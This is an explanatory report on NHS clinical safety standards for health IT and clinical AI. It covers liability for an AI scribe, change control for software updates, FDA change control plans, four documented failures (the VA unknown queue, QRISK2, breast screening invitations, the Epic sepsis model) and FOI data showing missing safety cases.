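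Clinical AI is usually designed to make a recommendation, which the clinician either accepts or sets aside to decide without it. The clinician often can't tell whether the recommendation is sound. For example, a doctor using a system that recommends diabetes treatment may not know that it is less accurate for some ethnic groups. People also tend to trust automated advice too much, so the doctor may begin to doubt their own correct judgement. Yet NHS guidance leaves the final decision with the professional and warns that they may be legally accountable for it.

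The law then makes the clinician the easiest person to sue. A patient who sues the software company under product liability law must identify and prove a defect in an opaque system, which is difficult and expensive. The Consumer Protection Act 1987, the main law on defective products, appears not to cover software supplied without hardware. A negligence claim against a doctor requires less evidence, and because employers are liable for their employees' negligence, the hospital can pay. The doctor could try to recover some of the money from the software company under the Civil Liability (Contribution) Act 1978, but would have to show that the company was also liable to the patient. The company may also have excluded such claims by contract.

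The scribe only partly fits this account. The doctor using it was in the room when the patient mentioned the allergy, and does not need to understand the model to see that the draft leaves it out. But it is harder to notice something missing than something wrong, especially at the end of a long clinic. Medical Protection's *Closing the AI liability gap* (2026) includes scribes among the tools that raise concerns about who would be liable. It also warns of a double bind in which doctors may face negligence claims both for following bad AI outputs and for rejecting good ones.

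Medical Protection supports more than 300,000 healthcare professionals, including when patients bring claims against them, so it has an interest in shifting liability away from them. Its two case studies, on an excessive dose of warfarin and a missed lung cancer, are hypothetical. It accepts that the volume and nature of AI claims may not become clear for years. The "liability sink" is a prediction based on how the law works, and no series of court cases has confirmed it yet.

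### Replies to the argument

Smith and colleagues argue that a lawsuit can harm a clinician professionally and personally even when the employer pays. They also argue that a software company safe from claims has no incentive to improve its product beyond what profit requires. Lawton and colleagues add that the employer is liable for its staff only if the clinician is found to be at fault. They warn that clinicians involved in patient safety incidents can develop depression or post-traumatic stress, or even die by suicide.

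A stronger objection is that the doctor is in charge and ought to catch mistakes. Smith and colleagues think this is fair when the advice comes from a colleague, whose reasoning the doctor can question, but less fair when the hospital bought the system because it can do things that doctors can't. Health Education England similarly says that a clinician can't reasonably be accountable for a prediction they can't explain, but may be accountable for a decision based on it. The objection is stronger for a scribe, since any doctor can compare a short draft with a conversation that has just ended, though this depends on whether the trust has left enough time between appointments.

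Smith and colleagues conclude that clinicians and software companies should share moral responsibility. In their view, people are responsible for an action's consequences if they acted freely and could reasonably have foreseen them. The scribe's maker seems to meet both conditions, because it chose to sell to hospitals and foresaw the missing allergy in its own hazard log. The doctor's freedom is less certain if the trust has paid for the scribe and expects everyone to use it. Their conclusion is about ethics, and a court could reach a different one.

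The taskforce disputes that the law has a large gap. SCL's *UKJT says English law already has the tools to address AI harms* (2026) reports the taskforce's finding that victims have remedies even without AI-specific legislation. The trust's non-delegable duty could allow a patient to sue the trust over a fault in the tool without focusing the case on the doctor's conduct. Liability would then fall roughly where DCB0160 places responsibility for accepting the risk. However, Clyde & Co reports that professionals who fail to oversee AI outputs properly risk a finding of negligence, and a doctor who approved a draft unread would be a clear example.

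Clyde & Co also describes a case in which the patient could end up with nothing. If a clinician reasonably relied on the tool but its output was wrong, the defence will argue that there was no negligence and the claim must fail. The patient would then have to consider suing the developer, with the difficulties that Lawton and colleagues describe. Suing companies further up the supply chain might not help, because the taskforce thinks developers of general-purpose models won't usually be liable for harms they couldn't foresee, according to Legal IT Insider's *AI liability clarified*.

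Medical Protection wants the UK to treat AI systems as products subject to strict liability, which means a patient does not have to prove negligence. Its model is the European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, which covers software, bars companies from excluding liability by contract, and lets courts presume a defect in some technically complex cases. Medical Protection expects the directive to apply in Northern Ireland from 9 December 2026, but not in Great Britain, where the Law Commission is reviewing the existing rules. Stricter liability would give makers a reason to count all 200 cases in the illustration, because they might have to pay for them.

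Lawton and colleagues also recommend that software show the likely results of each option instead of recommending a treatment, and leave the clinician and patient to discuss them. They think clinicians would be more comfortable accepting liability for a decision they understood and controlled. A scribe could similarly list, beside each draft, any clinical facts from the conversation that the draft omits. The doctor could check a short list quickly, but the maker would still need to measure how often the list itself missed an allergy.

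## Who reassesses safety when the system changes

The trust's leaders accept the risk of a missing allergy only for the version of the scribe that their staff assessed. The maker will probably change the scribe within months, perhaps within days. After each change, somebody has to decide whether the argument in the safety case reports still holds.

### The clauses on change

Clause 7.3 is much the same in both standards. Each organisation must apply its risk management process to any modification or update, in proportion to the change, and must reissue its safety case report if the clinical risk changes. Correcting a misspelt menu might need one line in a record, while a new feature that suggests prescriptions would need another hazard workshop.

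Clause 7.1.3 of DCB0129 also requires the manufacturer to record the released configuration, and clause 7.3.4 requires an audit trail of versions and patches. If a patient reacts to penicillin in June because of a note from March, the manufacturer needs that trail to find out which version drafted the note and whether a later patch has fixed the fault.

The deployer must also assess its own customisation of the system (DCB0160, clause 7.1.1), such as a note template that the trust writes for its diabetes clinic, and decommissioning, which means taking a system out of use (clause 7.4). Withdrawing a scribe is hazardous because doctors who have spent two years checking drafts would have to write notes again, possibly in appointments that managers shortened when the scribe was introduced. Any drafts still awaiting approval could also be lost when the supplier's account closes.

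### Notice, refusal and significance

Clause 7.3 sets no notice period, so a maker can announce an update and release it the same day. The standards do not explicitly give the trust a right to refuse an update or stay on the old version, nor do they set a shared threshold for what counts as a significant change. The maker may classify an update as cosmetic and leave its report unchanged, while the trust, if it knew about the update, would consider it a change in risk.

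Both standards come with implementation guidance, but the guidance can't fill these gaps with binding rules. NHS Digital's *Clinical risk management standards* explains that the specification sets the requirements, while the guidance interprets them and suggests ways to meet them. So a supplier could ignore a notice period that appeared only in the guidance.

An unconditional right to refuse would cause problems too. A trust could use it to delay a security patch, or a fix for a fault that was already dropping allergies from notes. If fifty trusts each stayed on a version of their choice, the maker would have to test and support many versions at once. A workable right would need an exception for urgent fixes and an end date for support of the old version.

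For now, the parties have to negotiate such terms themselves. A scribe that summarises probably counts as a medical device, and the NHS's *Managing changes to medical devices after adoption* suggests that adopters of devices agree a process for managing change with the developer. It notes that an adopter has no duties under device law when a device changes, so the trust's obligation to reassess comes from DCB0160. It advises adopters to consider a new safety evaluation after a "significant change" but doesn't define the term.

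### One update to the note template

Suppose doctors complain that the scribe's notes are cluttered with empty headings, so the maker changes the template to show a heading only when the scribe has something to put under it. Before the update, if the scribe detected no allergy, the draft read "Allergies: not discussed". A doctor who had just heard about a penicillin allergy would probably notice that this was wrong. After the update, the draft has no allergy line, so the doctor has no wrong entry to notice.

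The maker's team should start with its hazard log, which lists the permanent allergy heading as a control. Suppose it then reruns its recorded consultations and finds that the scribe still drops an allergy in 10 of every 1,000 consultations that mention one. This test doesn't measure the doctor's chance of noticing an omission, which the update affects. If doctors used to catch 8 of the 10 omissions and now catch 5, the number that reach the patient's record rises from 2 to 5 per 1,000. In this illustrative example, the risk more than doubles while the software's accuracy stays the same.

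The maker could avoid the problem by exempting the allergy heading from the new rule. If it releases the update unaltered, the clinical risk changes, so it must reissue its safety case report. Either way, it records the new configuration and adds the version to its audit trail.

The trust's clinical safety officer may learn of all this from a release note that reads "Cleaner notes: empty headings no longer appear". The officer then has to work out what in the trust depended on those headings. The training course may have taught doctors to check the allergy line first. The diabetes clinic's template may or may not inherit the change. Another program might copy the text under "Allergies" into letters to general practitioners, and those letters could now lack an allergy section. The maker can't know about any of these unless the trust has told it.

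A careful officer would try the new version on a few mock consultations, warn the doctors, and ask the lead consultant to compare more notes than usual with their transcripts for the first few weeks. If the risk has changed, the trust must reissue its own report. If the officer concludes that the new template is unsafe and the maker won't alter it, the trust's only sure way to avoid the update is to stop using the scribe. Clause 7.4 requires an assessment of stopping, too.

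### Changes that leave the software alone

The trust can also make the scribe more dangerous without any update. Safehand's *Review of the DCB 0129/0160 standards part 4* (2025) notes that clause 7.3 of DCB0160 applies to "modifications or updates of the deployed Health IT System". In the consultancy's experience, new hazards also appear when a hospital uses the same system differently, for example by expanding a 10-user pilot to 2,000 users, moving the system from ordinary wards to intensive care, or connecting it to a new source of data.

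If the trust extended the scribe from outpatient clinics to the emergency department, the software would have to handle noise, interruptions and several people talking at once, and doctors would have less time to read drafts. Yet clause 7.3, read literally, would not require a reassessment. Safehand proposes adding "any changes to how the system is implemented" to the clause. Some of the changes it lists, such as new settings, arguably fall under customisation already, but adding more users or moving to a different kind of ward does not.

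The NHS guidance for adopters is broader than the clause on this point, because it includes changes in the operating environment among the reasons for a new evaluation. It says adopters should tell the developer about these changes, since a change of use may require new approvals. In its example, a hospital plans to update the operating system a device runs on. The developer has to make sure the device still performs safely, and can test it before the update only if the hospital gives warning. However, the guidance describes itself as best practice, so a trust that skipped this step would not necessarily be breaking a rule.

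Safehand finds that some trusts put every system change through a formal procedure, while in others the safety team has to keep asking colleagues what they are planning. It recommends that both standards require a formal procedure for identifying, communicating and assessing changes that affect safety. This seems the more useful of its two proposals, since a trust can't assess a change in proportion to its risk without knowing about it.

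### 428 reviews a year

A trust has many systems besides the scribe. If it runs about 107, roughly the average in figures discussed in a later section, and each has one relevant update a quarter, its safety team has 428 reviews to do a year (107 × 4), or about eight a week. If each had one every two weeks, the total would be 2,782 (107 × 26). The table converts both totals into full-time staff, assuming one person works 220 days a year and 7.5 hours a day.

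| Average time per review | Staff needed for 428 reviews | Staff needed for 2,782 reviews |
|---|---|---|
| One hour | 0.3 | 1.7 |
| Half a day | 1.0 | 6.3 |
| One day | 1.9 | 12.6 |

The time per review is a guess, and few trusts would have all their systems on a two-week cycle. Clause 7.3 requires only effort in proportion to the change, so many reviews should take minutes. But somebody has to read the release note and understand the system before deciding that a review can be short, and a note about formatting could easily mislead them, as the template update shows.

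At one trust, RDaSH, the clinical safety team below director level has two clinical safety officers and a support officer. One of the officers is also the head of information quality. The trust's policy covers all updates and upgrades, as well as local customisation. The team also runs hazard workshops for new systems, audits the trust's own safety work every year and coordinates annual audits of suppliers. It could manage 428 reviews if most were short, but would have little time left for a difficult one.

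RDaSH assesses its legacy systems (old ones already in use) only when it renews them. This is an understandable way to ration the work, but until a system is renewed, there is no earlier assessment to compare its updates with.

### Releases every two weeks

The change clauses best suit software that arrives in stages. The manufacturer finishes a version, completes its safety case report and delivers both to the hospital, which does its own assessment before switching the system on. The glossary in RDaSH's policy defines a release as a specific configuration that the manufacturer delivers to a health organisation. With this arrangement, the trust doesn't need a formal notice period, because nothing changes until its own staff install the new version.

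Many suppliers now host their software themselves and change it continually. One reason NHS England gives for reviewing the standards is this shift from "waterfall" projects, with a single sequence of steps, to "agile" development in short cycles. When a supplier hosts a single version for all its customers, an update can reach fifty hospitals at once, even if none of them has finished assessing it.

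Patients Know Best, for example, supplies online patient records to the NHS. According to its *DCB0129 / DCB0160*, the company releases a new version at least every two weeks and updates its clinical safety report monthly, with sign-off by its clinical safety officer. Because it releases versions more often than it updates the report, a hospital that waited for the updated report might already be using the version it described. The company advises customers to follow its blog for planned releases and a mailing list for recent ones.

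It also runs automated tests on each release, plans how to reverse it, and announces upgrades well in advance. Customers can choose when to start using new functions, which gives them some of the control that clause 7.3 omits. Small releases have a safety advantage too, because engineers can trace a fault more easily to one of three changes than to one of three hundred, and a fix reaches every hospital quickly.

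The drawback is that small changes add up. If six updates to the scribe each raised the rate of missed allergies by 5%, each might look too minor to justify a new safety case report. Together they would raise the rate by about 34%, since 1.05⁶ ≈ 1.34. A reviewer who compared each version only with the one before would never see the full increase. Both organisations could guard against this by comparing each new version with the last one they issued a report for.

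NHS England's focus groups said the standards need to better cover areas including modern development practices and monitoring after implementation. Its consultation asked whether the standards should accommodate agile methods and whether lower-risk products should have fewer requirements. Fewer requirements for low-risk products would shorten the queue of 428 reviews. This would help the scribe less, because the scribe and even trivial changes to its formatting would presumably stay in a high-risk category.

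### Approving a range of changes in advance

The United States has tried another approach for medical devices. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) normally requires a new submission before a manufacturer makes a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. But a manufacturer can describe planned changes in a predetermined change control plan when it first applies to sell the device. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without another submission.

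The agency proposed the idea for AI in 2019, and Congress wrote such plans into law in December 2022. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) sets out what a plan for an AI-enabled device should contain, and FDA issued the current version in August 2025. The guidance is not binding, but it recommends three parts:

- a description of the specific changes that the manufacturer intends to make
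- a modification protocol, which covers data, retraining, testing and the release of updates, with pass marks set in advance
- an impact assessment, which weighs the benefits and risks of the changes and explains how the manufacturer will reduce the risks

For the scribe, the description might allow the maker to reorder, rename or hide any heading except allergies and current medicines. The template update would then fall outside the plan, and the maker would need to consider a new submission. *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025) notes that the August 2025 guidance also explains when a change still requires a new submission.

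If the description was looser, safety would depend on the protocol. The template update would pass a test that counted only the scribe's own omissions, but it might fail one in which doctors checked the drafts. That second test would also have to be large. Suppose the maker may release a version if no more than 2 missed allergies get past the doctors in 1,000 test consultations. By chance, a version with a true rate of 5 per 1,000 would pass about one time in eight, and a version with a true rate of 2 per 1,000 would fail about one time in three. An FDA reviewer can question a test like this before any hospital depends on it. Under DCB0129, the maker's own clinical safety officer approves the analysis, and each customer has to judge its quality separately.

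American law also provides some protection against gradual drift. Many devices reach the market because they are substantially equivalent to an existing one. If the existing device has a change control plan, the FDA must compare the new device with the version it originally cleared or approved, before any changes made under the plan. A competitor therefore can't use the changed version as its starting point.

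Hospitals have little part in this. The guidance is for manufacturers and FDA staff, and does not call for hospitals to approve the plan or reassess their own use of the device after an update. The FDA may require labelling that supports safe use as the device changes, and notification if the device doesn't work as intended under the plan. Healthcare Dive, a trade publication, reports that labelling should state that a plan exists and that users may need to install updates. Manufacturers should also specify whether changes will be automatic and whether they will vary between clinical sites. A hospital would still have to find out for itself that its letter-writing program relied on the allergy heading.

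The plan also applies only to software that is legally a medical device, which in the United States may exclude a scribe that merely drafts notes. But the NHS could use the same method without the regulator. The maker would attach a list of permitted changes and tests to its safety case report, and each trust would check the list once against its own templates and connected programs. If the lists covered three-quarters of updates, the 428 annual reviews would fall to 107, after an initial review of each list. The trust could also make its agreement conditional on advance notice of any change outside the list, which clause 7.3 does not provide. A small general practice would struggle to judge whether the tests were adequate, so a national body would probably have to judge them once for everyone.

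## Four health IT failures between supplier and user

Investigators have examined several failures in which neither the supplier nor the user of a health IT system dealt with a fault in time. Four are documented well enough to ask who knew about the fault and whose job it was to act. Two happened in England and two in the United States, where the NHS standards don't apply. The four cases can't show how common such failures are, because they include only failures that were investigated.

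### The "unknown queue" at Veterans Affairs

On 24 October 2020 the Mann-Grandstaff medical center in Spokane, Washington, became the first hospital of the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) to switch to a new electronic record system, supplied by Cerner, which Oracle later bought. When doctors ordered a scan, a test or a follow-up appointment, they chose a location from a drop-down menu. The menu included locations that Cerner's software hadn't matched to that kind of order. If a doctor picked one of these, the system accepted the order without warning and filed it in a list called the unknown queue, which hospital staff couldn't see. The VA's old system would have warned the doctor and refused the order.

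*New Electronic Health Record's Unknown Queue Caused Multiple Events of Patient Harm* (VA Office of Inspector General, 2022) reports that more than 11,000 orders had been lost by June 2021. Four days after the record system launched, patients were asking about scans that nobody had booked, and a radiology technician reported lost orders to Cerner. The next day, Cerner's service desk found over 2,000 of them.

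The hospital therefore learned of the problem within a week, but measuring the harm and fixing the software took much longer. VA clinicians began a formal review of affected patients in June 2021. Cerner removed the unmatched locations from the menu that September and added a warning for doctors in February 2022, more than 15 months after the technician's report. Until March 2022 the hospital couldn't list the stranded orders itself and relied on a daily report from a Cerner employee.

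The clinicians made 1,286 assessments and identified 149 adverse events. They rated two as major harm, 52 as moderate and 95 as minor. On the VA's scale, minor harm means no injury and no extra care. In one of the major cases, a psychiatrist ordered a follow-up appointment in four weeks for a homeless veteran at risk of suicide. The order went into the queue, but nobody booked the appointment. Six weeks after the first visit, the veteran called a crisis line with a suicide plan and was admitted to hospital.

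Cerner knew about the queue long before the VA did. VA OIG found that customers were discussing problems with it on a Cerner help forum as early as 2014. A Cerner leader said that all the company's clients had the queue and that "they monitor and work through" it. The inspectors found no evidence that Cerner had given the VA usable information about the queue before the launch. The vice president Cerner had put forward as its expert on the queue didn't know of any either.

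The VA's leadership disputed much of this. In a reply printed with the report, Deputy Secretary Donald Remy described the queue as a failsafe that catches orders the system can't deliver, and blamed unfulfilled orders mainly on human error. Remy wrote that VA and Cerner staff had discussed the queue in January 2020 and at a workshop later that year, and called the backlog "a shared failure of process, not technology". Remy also objected to the total of 11,000 because it included 8,531 radiology orders, which Remy said came from walk-in patients and were not really unfilled. Excluding them would leave 2,512. The inspectors kept the higher figure because staff had to deal with the radiology orders too.

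According to Cerner's documents, a VA leader approved the use of the queue in January 2020. That leader and their supervisor told the inspectors they hadn't known about the queue before the launch, and the VA couldn't produce the email that supposedly recorded the approval.

The two sides also disagreed about whether the problem was over. Remy reported an average of 28 orders in the queue at Mann-Grandstaff during May 2022. The inspectors found 522 orders across six medical centers on the morning of a June meeting with VA leaders. Both numbers could be right, but only the second covers all the hospitals at risk. Remy added that local hospital leaders wanted to keep the queue now that they knew how to use it. This is plausible, since a list of undelivered orders is useful if somebody checks it every day. It also suggests that Cerner could have prevented a lot of harm by explaining the queue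 before the launch.

### Wrong codes in a heart-risk calculator

QRISK2 estimates a patient's chance of having a heart attack or stroke in the next ten years, and general practitioners in England used it to help decide whom to offer statins. ClinRisk developed the calculator, and another company, TPP, built it into SystmOne, its record system for general practices. To save the doctor typing, SystmOne filled in the calculator from the diagnoses and other entries in the patient's record. QRISK2 and SystmOne used different sets of clinical codes, so the link depended on a table matching one set to the other. If the table lacked a code for a relevant illness, the calculator could treat the patient as not having it.

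TPP identified errors in this matching in April 2016. In *Advice from NHS to practices affected by QRISK2 IT error*, Geddes told practices on behalf of NHS England that scores since 2009 might be wrong. The errors did not affect the online version of QRISK2, or scores for which a doctor had cleared the form and typed in the details by hand.

TPP estimated that 260,000 to 270,000 patients were affected, or about 100 in each of 2,600 practices, according to Digital Health's *QRisk2 in TPP “fixed” but up to 270,000 patients affected* (2016). These were patients whose scores may have been wrong, and far fewer would have received the wrong treatment. The company said most of the differences were too small to matter. The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency, which regulates medical devices in the UK, also judged the overall risk to be low. It announced the fix on 9 June (MHRA, 2016).

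Small errors mattered most near the threshold for treatment, which changed during those seven years. National guidance recommended statins at a ten-year risk of 20% until 2014, and at 10% afterwards. If SystmOne calculated 8% for a patient whose true risk was 12%, the error made no difference to treatment before the change, because both figures were below the threshold. Afterwards, the same error in the unchanged software could mean that the patient was not offered a statin.

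Overestimating a patient's risk could also cause harm. Grant Ingrams, a doctor on the general practitioners' IT subcommittee, asked in the doctors' magazine Pulse who would be responsible if a low-risk patient had taken a statin unnecessarily and suffered a side effect. Counting such cases would have been difficult because the corrected scores used each patient's latest data, so a higher score might reflect either the original error or the patient being several years older.

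It isn't clear when TPP first had reason to suspect the calculator. Pulse's *Practices blocked from using CV risk tool on IT system following errors* reports that, according to leaders of the profession, pop-up warnings of possible inaccuracy had appeared for some months before practices received lists of affected patients on 29 April. The calculator nevertheless kept running in SystmOne until May, when the regulator told TPP to disable it. The regulator said it would investigate why the tool had stayed active for so long.

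TPP could have found the fault years earlier by entering the same patients' details in both SystmOne's calculator and the online version and comparing the scores. Any practice could have done this too, but doctors had no particular reason to doubt a calculator inside their usual record system.

TPP and the MHRA gave slightly different accounts of the cause. TPP said that some codes were already missing from the tool before it was integrated, which would put part of the fault before TPP's own work on the link, and that errors in matching the codes then made things worse. The MHRA cited only code-mapping errors in its statement, and a spokesperson told Pulse that, as far as the agency knew, the problem affected only the interaction between the calculator and SystmOne. The online version worked correctly, which fits the MHRA's account, but ClinRisk's component for SystmOne could still have lacked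 codes that the online version didn't need.

### Breast screening invitations and the final age

On 2 May 2018 the Health Secretary, Jeremy Hunt, told Parliament that since 2009 an estimated 450,000 women in England had missed the invitation to their final breast screening. His advisers had blamed a computer algorithm. Officials cut the estimate to 174,000 in June and later to 122,000 (National Audit Office, 2019). The Independent Breast Screening Review (2018) concluded that the software had broadly worked as designed and that, under the rules the software followed, most of these women had not missed an invitation.

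Since the late 1980s the programme had chosen women by year of birth and invited them every three years, up to the year they turned 70. A woman first screened at 49, in the year she turned 50, would be invited again at 52, 55, 58, 61, 64 and 67. Her next invitation would have fallen in the year she turned 71, so the system did not send it. But under a service specification dated November 2013, women should receive invitations "until they reach the age of 71", which entitled her to an eighth screening, at 70.

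Public Health England, a new national agency, developed the specification, and NHS England used it in its contracts with local screening units. Nobody changed the software to match or told the units to work differently. The Independent Breast Screening Review thought the wording was a mistake by people who didn't know how the programme worked in practice. When Public Health England investigated in 2018, it treated the specification as the rule and applied it to women whose final screening was due as far back as 2009, four years before the specification was written.

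About 117,000 of the roughly 196,000 women on the resulting list were there only because of the specification. The reviewers found that, over nine years, about 5,000 women had missed an invitation they should have received. *Digital Health Technology Compliance With Clinical Safety Standards*, by Oskrochi, Roy-Highley and colleagues, lists the case as an IT failure that affected 122,000 women, but 5,000 is a better estimate of the number affected by software and user errors.

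Most of those errors seem to have come from an awkward process in which staff typed the same details of each group of women into two separate systems, and only the second entry determined who was invited. Delays at a unit could also push a woman past the age limit before her turn came. Different organisations ran the three systems involved, and none was responsible for how they worked together.

A smaller fault came from AgeX, a research trial of screening for younger and older women. From 2009 the software included code to assign women to the trial at random. This code worked out ages from a date that units entered in different ways, so it sometimes treated a woman of 69 as too old for routine screening. Temenos, the supplier that then maintained the software, questioned the use of this date in 2009. The government was the customer, and its official in charge of the product told Temenos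 to keep using the date, even though people knew that units used it inconsistently.

In March 2017 a screening unit in the West Midlands noticed that the software used only a woman's year of birth in selecting whom to invite, and asked for a change. Hitachi, which had taken over maintenance, replied that the software was inviting women as the screening programme had configured it to. Public Health England later said that Hitachi had treated the concerns as a local issue. Hitachi said that it had passed them on and that the agency had failed to act. The agency found the anomaly in its own data in December 2017 and informed ministers in March 2018.

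The trial's researchers, at the University of Oxford, say they never had access to the invitation software and that the mismatch with the specification was unrelated to AgeX. The reviewers largely agreed, although they found the trial's code had affected a small number of women. Since September 2018 the programme has used a woman's actual age on her birthday instead of the calendar year.

The reviewers didn't estimate how many women were physically harmed. They noted a lack of evidence on whether screening benefits women over 70, and Public Health England planned to examine the cases of individual women who later developed breast cancer. The announcement itself also caused harm. In a survey of women who had received letters, many reported anxiety or anger, including some who had never missed a screening they were due.

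### A sepsis model that did worse than its maker reported

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and patients do better if doctors treat it early. In 2018 Epic Systems, an American supplier of hospital records software, released a model that calculates each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes and can alert staff when the risk is high. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it.

In 2021 Andrew Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan published a test of Epic's sepsis model on 38,455 stays at their own hospital. They measured the area under the curve, which is the chance that the model gives a higher score to a random patient who develops sepsis than to a random patient who doesn't. Guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect model would score 1. Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83, but the Michigan team found 0.63. Hospital Pharmacy Europe describes these figures as shares of sepsis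 cases identified, which is a different measure. It also reports the team's estimate that staff who followed the alerts would have to evaluate 109 patients to find one case.

One of the researchers said Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. The two sides disagreed about what counts as sepsis and when it begins. Epic relied on billing codes, which the researcher considered too imprecise to be useful to hospitals or patients. Hospitals usually assign these codes after the stay, so they are a poor guide to whether an alert came early enough to help.

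The model also used antibiotic orders as an input. A doctor who orders antibiotics often suspects an infection already, so the model could score well by flagging patients whose doctors already suspected one. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, name this as one possible reason for the gap between Epic's results and those of independent researchers.

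The model's performance also depended on the hospital using it. University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that the model did worse in centres with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several conditions. Its score ranged from 0.47 to 0.83 across independent tests, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*. The top of that range matches Epic's best figure and the bottom is worse than guessing, so a hospital could not have used any single figure from the supplier to predict how well the model would work there.

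Each hospital had the patient records to run a test like Michigan's, yet about three years passed between the model's release and the study. The study measured the model's accuracy, so it doesn't show how many patients came to harm. Doctors still looked for sepsis themselves, and many of the patients the model missed would have received treatment anyway.

Epic released a second version in 2022, with a different type of model that each hospital can adjust using data from its own past patients. The 2026 study tested it on 227,091 hospital visits in four American health systems, all of which had done this. It scored between 0.82 and 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the first version at the same sites. Epic's figures for the new version, 0.83 to 0.86, agree well with these results.

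False alarms remain common. When the alert threshold was set to catch 60% of sepsis cases, only 13% to 26% of flagged patients had sepsis. That threshold was a score of 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta, so Michigan would have missed more cases if it had copied Emory's. The researchers advise every hospital to test the model locally. In August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using the second version, and more than 100 organisations were still using the first.

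### Which duty broke in each case

The table gives the main failure in each case and the likely effect of DCB0129 and DCB0160 if both sides had followed them.

| Case | Duty that mainly broke | Did the NHS standards apply? | Would they have caught it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unknown queue | Handover from supplier to hospital | No, it happened in the United States | Probably, if the hospital acted on the supplier's report |
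| QRISK2 | Identification of hazards | Partly: the first versions date from August 2009, and it is unclear whether they covered the calculator | Probably, if TPP tested the matching of codes |
| Breast screening | Change control | Arguably to the software, but not to the specification | Some of the 5,000 missed invitations, but not the mismatch |
| Epic sepsis model | Acceptance of risk | No, it happened in the United States | Only if hospitals measured accuracy themselves |

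At the VA, Cerner's design relied on somebody checking the queue, which made that check a transferred control. DCB0129 covers normal operation, so Cerner couldn't have left out the hazard by arguing that the queue worked as intended. Cerner should then have told the hospital in its safety case report to check the queue, and before the launch the hospital's clinical safety officer should have assigned someone to do it.

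If Remy's account is correct, though, some VA staff heard about the queue in 2020, but the information never reached the people who needed it. The NHS standards could fail in the same way, because they don't require the deployer to confirm that it has adopted a transferred control. Nobody could find the email about the queue, and a signed responsibility agreement, like the one in IEC 80001-1, would have been more useful.

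The VA's safety team rated each problem's severity, frequency and difficulty of detection, and judged the queue very difficult to detect. The NHS matrices described earlier have no scale for detection, so a fault that staff would notice immediately could get the same score as one that could stay hidden for years, as the QRISK2 error did.

For QRISK2, the hazard was easy to foresee, because any calculator that reads its inputs from a patient's record can read them wrongly. It was TPP's job to look for this in its own product, including the component from ClinRisk. The early standards may not have required this, because the calculator may count as a medical device and devices came into scope only in 2018. Even under the current versions, a team could write "incorrect score" in its hazard log, list "code mapping checked" as the control and still have a faulty table. Following the standards would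 have exposed the error only if somebody had tested the link with realistic patients, which TPP could have done once for all 2,600 practices.

In the breast screening case, the most important change was to the official specification of the service. DCB0160 requires reassessment when the system changes, but the system stayed the same. Safehand's proposal to also require reassessment when an organisation changes how it implements a system might not have helped either, because the units carried on as before. Somebody needed to compare the new specification with the software, but responsibility for the two was spread over several organisations.

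Whether the standards cover an invitation system is also debatable. Their definition of health IT is broad enough, but Oskrochi and colleagues note that later NHS guidance refers to products that influence care in "real-time or near-real-time", which is a poor description of a list of women to invite for a scan in a few months' time. If the standards did apply, introducing a new system in 2016 should have prompted a review of the double typing, which might have prevented some of the missed invitations after that date.

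Many hospitals began using the sepsis model's alerts without checking how well they worked on their own patients. DCB0160 would have required each hospital's leaders to accept the remaining risk, and a careful clinical safety officer would have asked for local evidence first. But the standard doesn't specify a statistical test, so a hospital could have copied Epic's figures into its safety case and formally complied.

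The Michigan study should then have led every hospital with the model to reconsider. Little in the clauses on change would require an English trust in that position to do so, because bad results at another hospital are neither a modification of its own system nor an incident among its own patients.

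## Why most NHS systems lack complete safety cases

The comparison of the four failures assumed that the supplier and the hospital had both followed the standards, but most NHS organisations can't show that they have. In early 2025 Oskrochi and colleagues asked England's NHS trusts and integrated care boards (bodies that plan and fund local services) how many digital systems they used and which safety case reports they held for them. For about 70% of the systems with usable data, the organisation held neither the manufacturer's report nor one of its own.

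### What the organisations reported

The team sent requests to 239 organisations under the Freedom of Information Act 2000, which obliges public bodies to disclose information they hold. These were 187 hospital, mental health and community trusts, 42 boards and 10 ambulance trusts. By June 2025, 204 had replied, and 178 of them had reported how many systems they had, for a total of 14,747 deployments. A deployment is one product in one organisation, so a scribe used at fifty trusts would count fifty times, once for each local safety case it needs.

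| Reports the organisation held | Share | Deployments | Out of |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer's and deployer's | 17.3% | 1,612 | 9,292 |
| Manufacturer's only | 8.7% | 746 | 8,560 |
| Deployer's only | 4.6% | 415 | 9,014 |
| Neither | 70.1% | 5,982 | 8,536 |

The shares add up to 100.7% because the team calculated each one from only the organisations that had answered the relevant question. Some organisations knew how many systems had both reports but not how many had only one. The different bases make little difference to the results. A larger limitation is that organisations with 5,455 deployments, 37% of the total, gave no usable answer about safety cases.

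The paper's headline figure of more than 10,000 systems without documented assurance is therefore partly an extrapolation. Organisations reported 5,982 such deployments, and applying the 70.1% to all 14,747 deployments gives about 10,300. The true number could be higher or lower, depending on how the organisations that didn't answer compare with those that did.

The median organisation held both reports for 25.6% of its systems. The pooled figure was lower, at 17.3%, because organisations with many systems tended to hold both reports for a smaller share of them. Thirteen organisations reported having both for every system they used, and sixteen reported no safety assessment for any system.

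### What a missing report shows

The figures depend on how each organisation understood the question. Trusts reported anything from 3 systems to 1,115, and one respondent counted only its "five core EPR systems" (electronic patient records). A trust that counts only its main systems will look better than one that also lists its clerical software, even if the second is more careful. Oskrochi and colleagues think the real gap is wider than they measured, because many organisations used too narrow a definition.

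There are probably further gaps among the 35 organisations that never replied and the 25 that replied without giving any numbers. Some of those 25 said they didn't hold the information, or that finding it would cost too much. One said it had "no central register for clinical systems". A trust that can't list its systems is unlikely to have a current safety case for each.

The study could also understate compliance, because a manufacturer may have written a good report that the trust never requested or has since lost. It measured what NHS organisations could produce, so it can't show how many manufacturers had failed to comply with DCB0129.

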